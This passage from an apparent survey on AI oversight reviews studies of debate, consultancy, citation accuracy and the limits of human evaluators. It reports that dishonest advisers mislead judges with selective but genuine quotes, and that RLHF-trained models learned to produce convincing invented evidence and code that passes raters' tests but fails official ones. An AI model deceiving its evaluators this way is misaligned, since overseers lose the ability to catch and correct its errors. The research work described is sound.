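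The large gains for the weaker models are less informative than the 5.5-point gain for the strongest model, because the judge could improve on Molmo-O just by siding with a better opponent. Even the strongest model's gain may be partly due to the judge's own abilities, since the judge was a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters and the debaters had about 7 billion each. When one debater was far better than the other, the judge sometimes did worse than the better debater would have done alone.

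The table doesn't show how much the judge lost by not seeing the image, because Adhikari and Lapata didn't test a judge who could see it. It also excludes questions on which the models agreed, where they might all have made the same mistake. Checking a model's claims against its own description can catch a careless error but not an invention that the model repeats consistently. Adhikari and Lapata warn that an eloquent model with a hallucinated description could mislead the judge, and suggest giving future judges partial access to the image.

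Testimony was still useful for training. Adhikari and Lapata fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, an older model that hadn't taken part, on the reasoning the judge wrote after the debates. Its average accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 45.3% to 52.1%. Fine-tuning it on the judge's reasoning from consultancies instead lowered its accuracy to 43.4%.

### Do cited pages support the claims?

Outside these experiments, people mostly get evidence from AI systems as citations. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) introduced GopherCite, an early system that backed up its answers with quotations, much like the verified quotes in the debate studies. Today's assistants more often attach a link to a sentence. The link shows where the evidence is supposed to be, but readers have to open the page to check that it is there, and they seldom do.

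Liu and colleagues audited four AI search engines in 2023. According to the summary in *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026), citations fully supported only 51.5% of the engines' sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

Two 2026 audits of AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results, reached very different conclusions. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) split the summaries into 98,020 claims and found that 89% were consistent with the cited pages. Another 7% appeared on none of the cited pages, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and the cited pages disagreed with each other about the rest. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,474 summaries on medical topics and found support for only 47.1% of the statements it could score.

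Part of the gap may come from the subject matter, but the two audits also used different tests. The first compared each claim with every page the summary cited, while the second compared each statement only with the pages cited for it. A true sentence with the wrong link could therefore pass the first test and fail the second. The medical audit also used a model called HallOumi to check whether the citations supported the statements. It could score only about half of the statements, and another 21% were factual statements with no citation.

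Longer reports written by AI research agents have similar problems. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, so a reader who clicked on a link and glanced at the page would usually find nothing wrong. But the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the specific claims, depending on the model.

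Onweller and colleagues found that agents' citations became less accurate as the agents searched more. When they raised the limit on how many times an agent could use its search tools from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that the models mix up facts when combining many sources. This is a problem for oversight because reports with more sources are also harder to check.

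These figures probably overstate how often the agents got things wrong. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the researchers applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including any that the agent had not meant it to cover. The model that checked the claims also counted uncertain cases as failures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports much better results from a 2025 benchmark, in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from that benchmark, so the results may depend heavily on the scoring method as well as the models.

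An unsupported claim can still be true. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found many unsupported claims in answers about the weather, apparently because Google took the temperatures and wind speeds from its own data feeds rather than the pages it cited. Those numbers may well have been right, but a reader couldn't have confirmed them by following the links.

### True quotes that mislead

An adviser can mislead a judge with an accurate quotation. Suppose a story contains the sentences "The captain told them the ship had left on Tuesday. He was lying." An adviser who wants the judge to believe that the ship left on Tuesday can quote only the first sentence. The program will verify the quotation because every word is in the story.

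Michael and colleagues' results suggest that this is a serious problem when there is only one adviser. In 52% of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong judgment, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did (5.8% compared with 3.5%), yet judges were right less often (74% of the time, compared with 84% in debates). Who selects the evidence seems to matter more than how much genuine evidence the judge sees.

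Debate addresses this by letting the opponent quote the next sentence. That works if the opponent has noticed it, has room left to quote it, and gets another turn. In a quarter of the debates that the judge got wrong, the judge decided after a single round, before either side could respond to the other.

Some facts are hard to prove by quotation. If the captain never apologised, no excerpt can show that, just as no light pixel could show the gap in a 5. The honest debater can only challenge the other side to quote an apology and hope the judge draws the right conclusion when none appears.

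An ordinary citation has one advantage over a verified quote, which is that a reader who follows the link can read the surrounding text, including whatever the model left out. A judge with only a verified excerpt knows that the words are genuine but can't see the text around them.

### Letting the evaluator choose what to check

The adviser can quote selectively because it decides which part of the evidence to show. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a procedure in which a person accepts a model's claim only after the claim passes a series of checks that the person selects. A check counts as evidence only if a false claim has a known chance of failing it, whatever the model says.

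The paper's example is a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Before the conversation starts, the organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as that no speaker is in two sessions at once. The organiser then draws a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If there are *J* requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, each draw has at least a 1/*J* chance of finding a problem.

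People make mistakes when they check things, and the procedure allows for that. Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out properly, and let *c* be the lowest chance that they do carry it out properly. A false claim then passes with a probability of at most

*q̄* = 1 − *c* × (1 − *q*).

The organiser keeps a running score, which starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/*q̄*, and the organiser rejects the claim if any check fails. They accept it if the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk they are willing to take of accepting a false claim, and reject it if they run out of time first.

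The paper proves that this keeps the risk at or below δ however the model behaves. When a claim is false, the chance of losing everything at each check at least cancels out the gain from passing, so the claim's score can't rise on average. If δ is 5%, the organiser accepts at a score of 20. A score that starts at 1 and doesn't rise on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20.

A second theorem gives a lower bound on the chance that a true claim is accepted. The bound is found by multiplying together, for every check needed, the probability that the model gives an adequate answer and the probability that the person carries out the check correctly. A longer review therefore creates more opportunities for a mistake that gets a true claim rejected.

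Random checks are a poor way to find a single error in a long list. With 20 requirements and a flawless organiser, *q* is 0.95, and the score doesn't reach 20 until the 59th check. The organiser would do better to go through the whole list once. If the model and the organiser each get 99% of their steps right, the procedure takes 60 checks, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a conflict-free schedule drops to about 30%.

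They work much better when any error affects many possible checks. Suppose a model claims to have multiplied two large matrices (tables of numbers). Freivalds' check multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of zeros and ones. If the product is wrong anywhere, the two sides differ at least half the time, so a wrong answer has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five checks.

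In the paper's worked example, five of these checks limit the risk of accepting a wrong product to 3.3%, which meets the 5% target, and accept a correct one at least 91% of the time. Doing the whole multiplication by hand with the same total effort limits the risk only to 6.2%, because the person is more likely to make a mistake. These numbers depend on how demanding the paper assumes each task is. If the full multiplication were half as demanding as assumed, it would also meet the target. The paper has no human participants. Its simulations used a second model as the checker, and the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

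The guarantees also apply only to claims that are definitely true or false and that someone can break down into suitable checks. A timetable meets those conditions, but a summary of a novel probably doesn't.

### Checking a claim without seeing the evidence

Sometimes the evidence is too confidential for an evaluator to see any of it. For example, an employer may need to know that someone is fit to work at heights without reading their medical records. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, studied whether an AI system could give a zero-knowledge proof of such a conclusion, meaning a proof that the conclusion is correct that reveals nothing else. This is difficult because checking the conclusion may require answers from an outside source, such as a physician who reviews the records or a laboratory test. The paper calls any such source an oracle.

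They first show that no method can do this for every task. The proof uses a huge table with a row for every possible molecule and a column for every laboratory test, filled with random results. An AI system claims to know a molecule that passes all the tests but does not reveal which one. A dishonest system could pick a molecule at random and behave exactly as if it had passed. The evaluator can tell the difference only by looking up that molecule's results, which requires knowing which molecule it is.

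The result holds even if the evaluator has far more time than the original task took, and it also holds for debate. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can tell the judge the secret. If only one knows it, the opponent and the judge together are in the same position as the single evaluator in the first proof.

They also show that the problem goes away if the oracle signs its answers. A digital signature lets anyone confirm that an answer is genuine without asking the question again. The AI system can then use standard cryptography to prove that it has a complete set of signed answers leading to its conclusion, without revealing the questions or answers. The evaluator can check the proof quickly without consulting the oracle. Hash functions turn data into short codes, and apart from the signatures, the method needs only the common assumption that nobody can find two inputs with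 the same code.

Like the program that verifies quotes, the signatures let the evaluator check that the evidence is genuine, but the evaluator doesn't have to see any of the source. The method also limits selective quotation, because a procedure fixed in advance determines which questions the system has to ask, and the system can't leave out an unfavorable answer. But the evaluator has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to keep the signing key safe. A physician's signature proves that the physician gave that opinion of the records, but the opinion could still be wrong.

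## Sandwiching experiments with the source hidden or shown

Testing an oversight method requires an independent way of knowing the right answers. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, suggested running such tests on tasks where a model outperforms some people but not others. Her main example was health advice. GPT-3, then a leading language model, had learned from a lot of text about symptoms and remedies, but by default it wrote what a random internet user might say. Someone who knows little medicine would struggle to tell whether its advice was as good as it could be.

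Cotra named this design "sandwiching". A less capable group of people tries to use the model to match experts' judgments. In the programming example in *AI alignment prize suggestion*, expert software engineers first train a coding model with demonstrations and feedback, and people who can't code then try to reach the same standard by some other process. In the comments on her post, Cotra agreed that the experts should contribute nothing to that process, since researchers want a method that will still work on models no expert can check.

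One commenter replied that businesses have faced this problem for centuries. An owner who hires a lawyer to draft a contract knows what the deal should achieve but can't judge the drafting, and the commenter expected an owner who also knew contract law to get a much better contract. Another commenter suggested two easy ways to create the less capable group, and later experiments used both. Researchers could take people who can do the task and either give them too little time or withhold some relevant facts from them.

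### Missing knowledge and missing time

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version of the proposal in 2022. An answer key replaced the experts, and participants could chat with the model, a 52-billion-parameter assistant, but couldn't retrain it. Participants answered 100 four-choice questions with the assistant and then another 100 without it, so any benefit from practice would have made the assistant look less useful.

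Participants had limited knowledge of the exam questions, which came from MMLU, a benchmark covering school, university and professional subjects, and they had few ways to check what the assistant told them. On the questions about QuALITY stories, they had limited time, with the whole story on screen for five minutes.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed stories |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
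| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people alone, votes combined | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 points on both tasks, so they weren't just copying its answers. On the exam questions, where they had no source, they cross-examined the assistant. Some asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation in between to check whether its answers were consistent. On the stories, where they had the text, they asked the assistant for a quotation and looked it up, or searched for a distinctive term it had mentioned, such as "radium gun", so they could read the relevant passage themselves.

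Combining four people's votes added 9 points on the stories but less than 3 on the exam questions. Voting removes mistakes that people make separately, so the smaller gain suggests people often got the same exam questions wrong. That would happen if the assistant gave several of them the same false fact and none could check it.

Bowman and colleagues also measured the average gap between people's confidence and their accuracy. With the assistant, it fell from 17 points to 7 on the stories but rose from 6 to 12 on the exam questions. At the highest level of confidence, the four people's combined vote was right 88% of the time on the stories and 81% on the exam questions. This is what one would expect if having the source helps people recognise when to trust a model, although the two tasks differ in many other ways.

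The results come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues recruited five for each but removed the top scorer, who outscored the model without help and so couldn't serve as part of the less capable group. Working alone, the person removed from the exam task scored 84%, and the person removed from the story task scored 89%. The researchers thought the first was unusually good at trivia and the second at speed-reading, for whom five minutes with the story was evidently enough. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked. Someone overseeing a model on questions with unknown answers wouldn't get that feedback.

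### Excerpts helped, but arguments didn't

Two other experiments used QuALITY stories to test early forms of debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to read the stories and argue for assigned answers, without telling them which answers were right. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three short excerpts from the story. Then 194 crowdworkers had 90 seconds to choose between a right and a wrong answer. They could always see the story. Depending on the condition, they also saw either the excerpts for both answers or the excerpts and the arguments.

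About half the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried and careful readers in earlier tests. Crowdworkers got 68.0% of these right with the story alone, 73.3% with the excerpts and 71.7% with the excerpts and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the remaining questions. Excerpts also cut the median time from 69 seconds to 54. In a follow-up survey, workers who said they read the excerpts were more accurate than those who didn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference. Nearly a quarter of the 91 respondents said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them.

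One possible explanation was that the two writers had never responded to each other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments. They also raised the time limit to five minutes and used only the 16 judges who had done best in a pilot. Judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with excerpts alone and 72.2% of the time when they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments. When the scoring rewarded judges for abstaining when unsure, the figures were 66.7% and 64.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

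Judges in both experiments had access to the source. In the single-turn version, clicking on an excerpt took the judge to its place in the story, so judges already had the best evidence for each side and could read the text around it. The arguments could help only by explaining that evidence, and they seem to have misled judges about as often as they helped them.

### Debates about stories the judge hasn't read

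Michael and colleagues did not let judges read any of the story except verified quotes, which they saw alongside the debaters' arguments. Twelve of the 19 participants belonged to New York University's debate team. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates between humans and 74% of 96 consultancies with a human consultant. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.04), and the consultancies began several months after the debates, with a somewhat different set of participants.

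The researchers also scored judges on their confidence. If *p* is the probability that a judge gave to the right answer, and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round, the score is

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*.

A judge who says 50% at the start and stops there scores −1. One who gives the right answer only a 5% chance loses more than 4 points, so confident mistakes lower a judge's score sharply. The average score was −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. Judges of consultancies were right three times in four, but on average they would have scored better by saying 50% at the start and stopping there.

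When GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, judges were 78% accurate in debates and 80% accurate in consultancies, a difference that wasn't significant. GPT-4 was worse than people at debating and also at deceiving judges. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for dishonest GPT-4 consultants. Judges did worse when GPT-4 argued for the right answer than when it argued for the wrong one, perhaps because they could spot its clumsy lies but were left unsure by its honest arguments.

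Michael and colleagues looked for the causes of the judges' mistakes, about 25 in each human format. A mistake could have several causes. The most common cause in consultancies was a dishonest consultant who withheld key evidence, and in debates it was an honest debater who used the evidence poorly. Judges also missed a clear argument from the honest side in 38% of the debates they judged wrongly and followed a false intuition in 29%. In 21%, the honest debater hadn't responded to the opponent, and in 13% the question was faulty.

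The researchers expect skill to affect debate and consultancy differently, because a better honest debater would find the evidence that these debaters missed, while a better dishonest consultant would hide evidence more effectively. The prediction for debate is less certain, because dishonest debaters would improve too.

Khan and colleagues tested this with models in place of human debaters. They had one model write up to 16 versions of each argument and another select the most persuasive. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because selection helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. More persuasive consultants, however, made judges less accurate. The models had all been trained with RLHF, which may have left them more room to improve at defending wrong answers than right ones.

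### How much of the gap an adviser closes

Khan and colleagues also measured how well judges did with no help. Their main results, for questions with two possible answers, were as follows.

| What the judge had | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 75.6% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | not tested (89% for other readers) |

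Under consultancy, the consultant argued for each answer in turn, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right exactly half the time. A judge could score well only by believing the consultant more often when the consultant was right than when the consultant was wrong. Model judges could barely do this, which explains their low score, while people were better at it.

The figures can show how much of the benefit of reading the story a judge gets from advisers instead. The share of the access gap recovered is

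(accuracy with the protocol − unaided accuracy) / (accuracy with the text − unaided accuracy).

The share is 0 if the advisers don't help and 1 if they help as much as the story does. For model judges, debate recovered (75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48), or about 62%, and consultancy recovered about 13%. Debate therefore made up for most of the accuracy that judges lost by not having the story, but reading the story would still have removed more than two-thirds of their remaining errors.

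The same calculation for human judges gives (88 − 60) / (89 − 60), or about 97%, which would make debate almost as good as reading the story. That figure is much less reliable, because Khan and colleagues didn't ask their own judges to read the stories. The 89% comes from annotators who helped build QuALITY and chose among four answers, not two. Khan and colleagues also kept only the questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly, so they expected people with the text to score above 89%.

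A small change in the assumed ceiling greatly changes the share of the gap that debate recovered for people. Michael and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 92.5% for similar questions by asking debaters who had read the story whether the official answer was correct. (The match with the model judges' 92.5% is a coincidence.) With that ceiling, the share falls to 86%, and if people with the text were always right, it would be 70%. The data support the claim that debate recovered most of the gap for people, but not the claim that it recovered nearly all of it.

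Michael and colleagues' results fit this range. Their judges' accuracy started close to 50%. Measured from there to the 92.5% ceiling, debate recovered about 80% of the gap and consultancy about 56%. With the same ceiling, consultancy recovered 55% of the gap for Khan and colleagues' human judges. Both studies used the same kind of story, but the advisers were humans in Michael and colleagues' study and models in Khan and colleagues'.

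Judges also had some idea of when they were likely to be right. Khan and colleagues discarded the human verdicts with less than 75% confidence, and accuracy on the remaining 65% of questions was 94%. An overseer could accept the confident verdicts and send the rest to someone with time to read the source. Letting judges question the debaters did not change their accuracy, which surprised the researchers, since judges could have asked for the evidence they lacked.

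### Judging when nothing is hidden

Kenton and colleagues extended these experiments to nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the adviser and four models as judges. Three sets came with an article that only the advisers could read. On these, three of the four judges did better after a debate than when they answered without the article, but the weakest, Gemma 7B, did not. No judge did as well after a debate as when it was given the article, even when it was much weaker than the debaters.

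On the questions with no article, which tested mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, the judge lacked only ability or knowledge. Debate still beat consultancy, but results were mixed when compared with the judge answering alone. As judges, GPT-3.5 did better after a debate (p = 0.037), Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and Gemma 7B did worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse, but the debaters were the same model and so had no advantage over it.

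The image questions are the closest of these to the case where an evaluator and a model share a photograph. Debate and direct answering didn't differ significantly (p = 0.11). Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could process images, so it again served as both judge and debater, and the result is little evidence about whether debate would help a weaker judge who can see the picture. The judge did significantly worse after talking to a consultant that was wrong half the time than when it answered alone, even though it could see the image throughout.

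Kenton and colleagues also analysed the cases in which the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, as a deployed assistant normally would. In consultancy, with only this adviser to hear from, judges were very accurate when it had chosen correctly and very inaccurate when it hadn't. Adding an opponent made judges slightly less accurate when the adviser was right and much more accurate when it was wrong. A developer who used the resulting verdicts for training would therefore reward fewer of the model's existing mistakes.

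The mixed results may be partly due to the judges' training. Kenton and colleagues suspect that ordinary training prepares models better for answering questions directly than for assessing debates. Training judges on debates might improve their results, but they didn't test this.

### When a critic is useful

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a judge who can see everything. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. In the debate version, a critic then said whether it agreed and why. The weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was correct. Neither the proposer nor the critic had to defend a position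 it judged wrong, so consultancy was a fairer baseline than in the earlier studies.

A judge that approves everything has high accuracy when most solutions are correct, so Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1. This is the average of two F1 scores, one for "correct" verdicts and one for "incorrect" verdicts. Each F1 score combines the share of those verdicts that are right with the share of solutions deserving that verdict that receive it. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves all of them has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only about 41%, because it identifies none of the incorrect solutions.

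The table shows the gain from debate over consultancy and how often the judge worked through the problem itself in a sample of cases it got right.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
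| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, and the changes in the last two weren't significant. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pairing fell to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the more reliable figure.

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that separate the pairings where debate worked from those where it failed. First, the critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge that sees only the problem and the solution. In the last two pairings, the critic had almost no such advantage. Second, the judge must check whether the critic's objection is correct. In the pairings where debate failed, judges often summarised what the proposer and critic had said instead of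 working through the problem, and they did this more often when a critic was present.

In every pairing, the conditions either both held or both failed, so the experiment can't show whether both are necessary. The researchers describe them as a hypothesis, since five pairings are too few to establish a rule. A more obvious predictor, whether the strong model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, didn't work because this was true in all five pairings, including the two where debate made no difference.

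In the successful pairings, the judge's false positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. A critic might point to an input on which a program gives the wrong output, or to a grid that breaks the proposed rule. The judge could check either one because it could see the problem and the solution. A second consultant that also argued for its own solution didn't provide the same benefit on the programming tasks, so the gain didn't come simply from more computation. Further rounds of argument didn't help either. Judges gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether they saw the full debate or only the opening statements.

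### People judging claims without a source

Carro and colleagues tested human judges on claims that had no source document. Their 100 pairs of true and false statements covered scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over each pair for three turns of at most 100 words. They collected 507 human judgments across five experiments, which also covered consultancy, group discussion and questions on related topics.

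In the basic debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards (p = 0.028). In the consultancy experiment, it fell from 51.25% to 48.75%, which wasn't a significant change.

The improvement is less impressive than it looks. The researchers had balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic, and the debate group happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing. Random changes of mind would also have moved its score towards 50%. Judging from the percentages, about 92 people took part in the debate experiment and 80 in the consultancy experiment. With samples of that size, chance could explain both the 9-point difference between the two groups' final scores and the amount by which the debate group's final score exceeded 50%.

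Combining several people's verdicts and giving more weight to confident ones produced a larger rise, from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate added little. Model judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 also appeared to get worse, though the change wasn't significant. The stronger models already answered most questions correctly without a debate, so a debate could improve few of their answers and could make some worse.

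### Does a hidden passage stand in for a smarter model?

Debate has helped judges most consistently when they couldn't read the source, and researchers disagree about what that means for overseeing more capable systems. Kenton and colleagues object that the judge in these experiments is only artificially weak, because it lacks the text rather than the ability to reason. Elasky and colleagues add that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of the gain comes from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking.

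Several results support the retrieval explanation. The crowdworkers who could see the story benefited from excerpts but not from arguments. Human judges in Khan and colleagues' debates most often erred because the debater arguing for the right answer made a weak case, usually by choosing quotes poorly. Kenton and colleagues found that the strength of the debaters mattered more when the judge couldn't see the article, presumably because the judge then depended on them for the facts.

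But the amount of evidence retrieved can't be the whole explanation. Michael and colleagues' consultants revealed more of the story than their debaters did, yet the judges they advised still did worse. Khan and colleagues set the same word limit for debate and consultancy and also found a large advantage for debate. In a debate, each side has a reason to show the judge evidence that the other left out, which a single adviser lacks. This is still retrieval, but an honest consultant can't easily prove they have done it, and a dishonest one will avoid it.

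The main reply to Kenton and colleagues' objection is that a difference in knowledge is one real form of the gap between an AI system and its overseer. Michael and colleagues point out that language models draw on far more text than any supervisor has read. A person who asks an AI system to review 300 contracts is in much the same position as a judge who hasn't read the story, because they could understand any of the contracts but don't have time to read them all. Oversight then mostly requires finding the decisive clause, and a method that does this well is valuable even if it teaches the overseer nothing about reasoning.

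The reply applies better to hidden sources than to closed-book claims. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that what a model learned in training may be hard to cite, and they limit their conclusions to debates in which the judge receives verified evidence. Carro and colleagues' debaters had no such evidence to show, and their judges reached 57.6% accuracy, compared with 84% and 88% in the story experiments. The participants, topics and length of the debates also differed, so we can't be sure that the lack of verified evidence explains the whole gap.

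Hidden-passage experiments are a poor guide to cases where the judge can't follow the reasoning. If someone can't follow a proof, a program confirming that a line appears in it won't help them understand it. Elasky and colleagues' experiment is more relevant, because the judge had all the material but lacked the ability to find the fault. Even there, the critic helped by directing the judge to something it could check, so the judge benefited from both the critic and access to the material.

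An experiment could separate the effects of source access and debate by using the same questions in four conditions, with the source hidden or shown and with or without a debate. Kenton and colleagues ran three of these conditions on their reading tasks, but not the one where the judge has both the article and the debate. That condition would show whether debate helps a judge find things in a source it can already read. Debate could also lower the judge's accuracy, as a wrong explanation did for people who had the passages in Si and colleagues' experiment.

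## When seeing the evidence is not enough

An evaluator who has the source can still accept a wrong answer. They may run out of time, misunderstand the source, trust the AI more than their own reading, or overlook something in plain view.

### Three minutes with the story

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested raters who had all the material but little time. On the reading task, 35 raters saw a QuALITY story, a question with two possible answers, and a model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right, far less than it takes to read such a story. On the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program solved a problem. They could write their own tests and run the program.

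The raters judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. The researchers trained one version of the story model with a reward model built for the task and another with a reward model built from general user preferences. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

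| Task and training reward | False positive rate, before and after RLHF | All rating errors, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The increases in the false positive rate reported in the paper's abstract, 24.1% and 18.3%, are in percentage points. In relative terms, raters accepted about 60% more wrong outputs on both tasks. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the model's accuracy, which barely improved anyway, can't explain the increase.

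Raters tried just as hard when judging the model's output after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on the stories, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests than before. With the task-specific reward, they still did worse than random guessing between the two answers.

Before training, the story model sometimes defended one answer and then switched to the other, which raters could notice without reading the story. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. It also quoted real lines selectively, so a rater who found the quotation in the story could still be misled. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so raters relied more on their tests. In one example, its program passed every test the rater wrote but 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's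 program.

Wen and colleagues gave all raters the same time limit, so the experiment doesn't show how much a longer limit would have helped. It would probably have helped a lot with the stories, since untimed readers agree on the answers. It might have helped less with the programs, because a rater also has to think of a test that exposes the fault.

### What the models saw during training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the models in the story experiment had much less evidence than the human raters. The reward model saw the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model in training saw an extract too short to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. On the programming task, the software cut short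 about a third of the problem descriptions.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the general-preference version of the training with a newer model that reasoned before answering, and they gave both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they removed the full story but kept the other changes, the model did little better than guessing. Access to the story made a large difference, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of giving it to the reward model from the effect of giving it to the trained model.

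Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as a deliberate design choice, because real evaluators also work with limited information. Chandna and colleagues replied that the original paper never mentions this choice and that developers would normally treat missing information as a bug. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, the programming experiment or the task-specific version.

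The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but it doesn't explain the raters' mistakes, because they had the full story and still accepted about two-thirds of the trained models' wrong answers. The training also resembles the problem Lang and colleagues modelled, because an evaluator without the source rewarded answers that merely looked good.

### Twenty minutes of research

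More time may not be enough if the evaluator doesn't know the subject. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 106 freelancers checked GPT-4's answers to 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the two options differed by a single word. Participants knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. They read its answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online.

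Participants chose the right answer 74% of the time. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so they would have done as well by accepting everything it said. Their research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. They earned $17.50 per question. A second group earned an additional $15 for each correct answer and did no better.

This evidence is about human checkers, and a newer model that made fewer mistakes wouldn't make people better at finding the ones that remained. The participants may have failed to find the relevant evidence, or found it and misunderstood it. Domain experts had helped the researchers reword the questions so that searching for the exact text wouldn't turn up the answer.

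Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the data from Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment. On the exam questions, participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the assistant. That pattern would appear if people answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answer to the rest. People using this strategy could score higher than either they or the model would alone, without anyone detecting a mistake. The pattern could also appear if people talked longer about harder questions.

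Experts also struggle when the material is long and scattered. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports. The specialists had proposed the research questions, in fields where they had published. The claims included 143 hidden tests with known answers, 120 of which contained a planted error such as a misattributed citation or a reversed cause and effect. The specialists were right on only 60.8% of the hidden tests, even though they reported high confidence and their full pay depended on passing these tests.

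These experts knew the subject and could look up any paper they needed. But checking one claim can take hours, and a report may contain hundreds of claims, so the low score probably reflects limited time and attention as well as gaps in knowledge. Attention was also a problem in *Mind2Web 2* (2025), which compared people with an automated verifier on 720 checks of long answers from AI search agents. A developer reviewed the cases where they disagreed and attributed 27 to human error and 7 to verifier error. The review didn't cover mistakes that both made.

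### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

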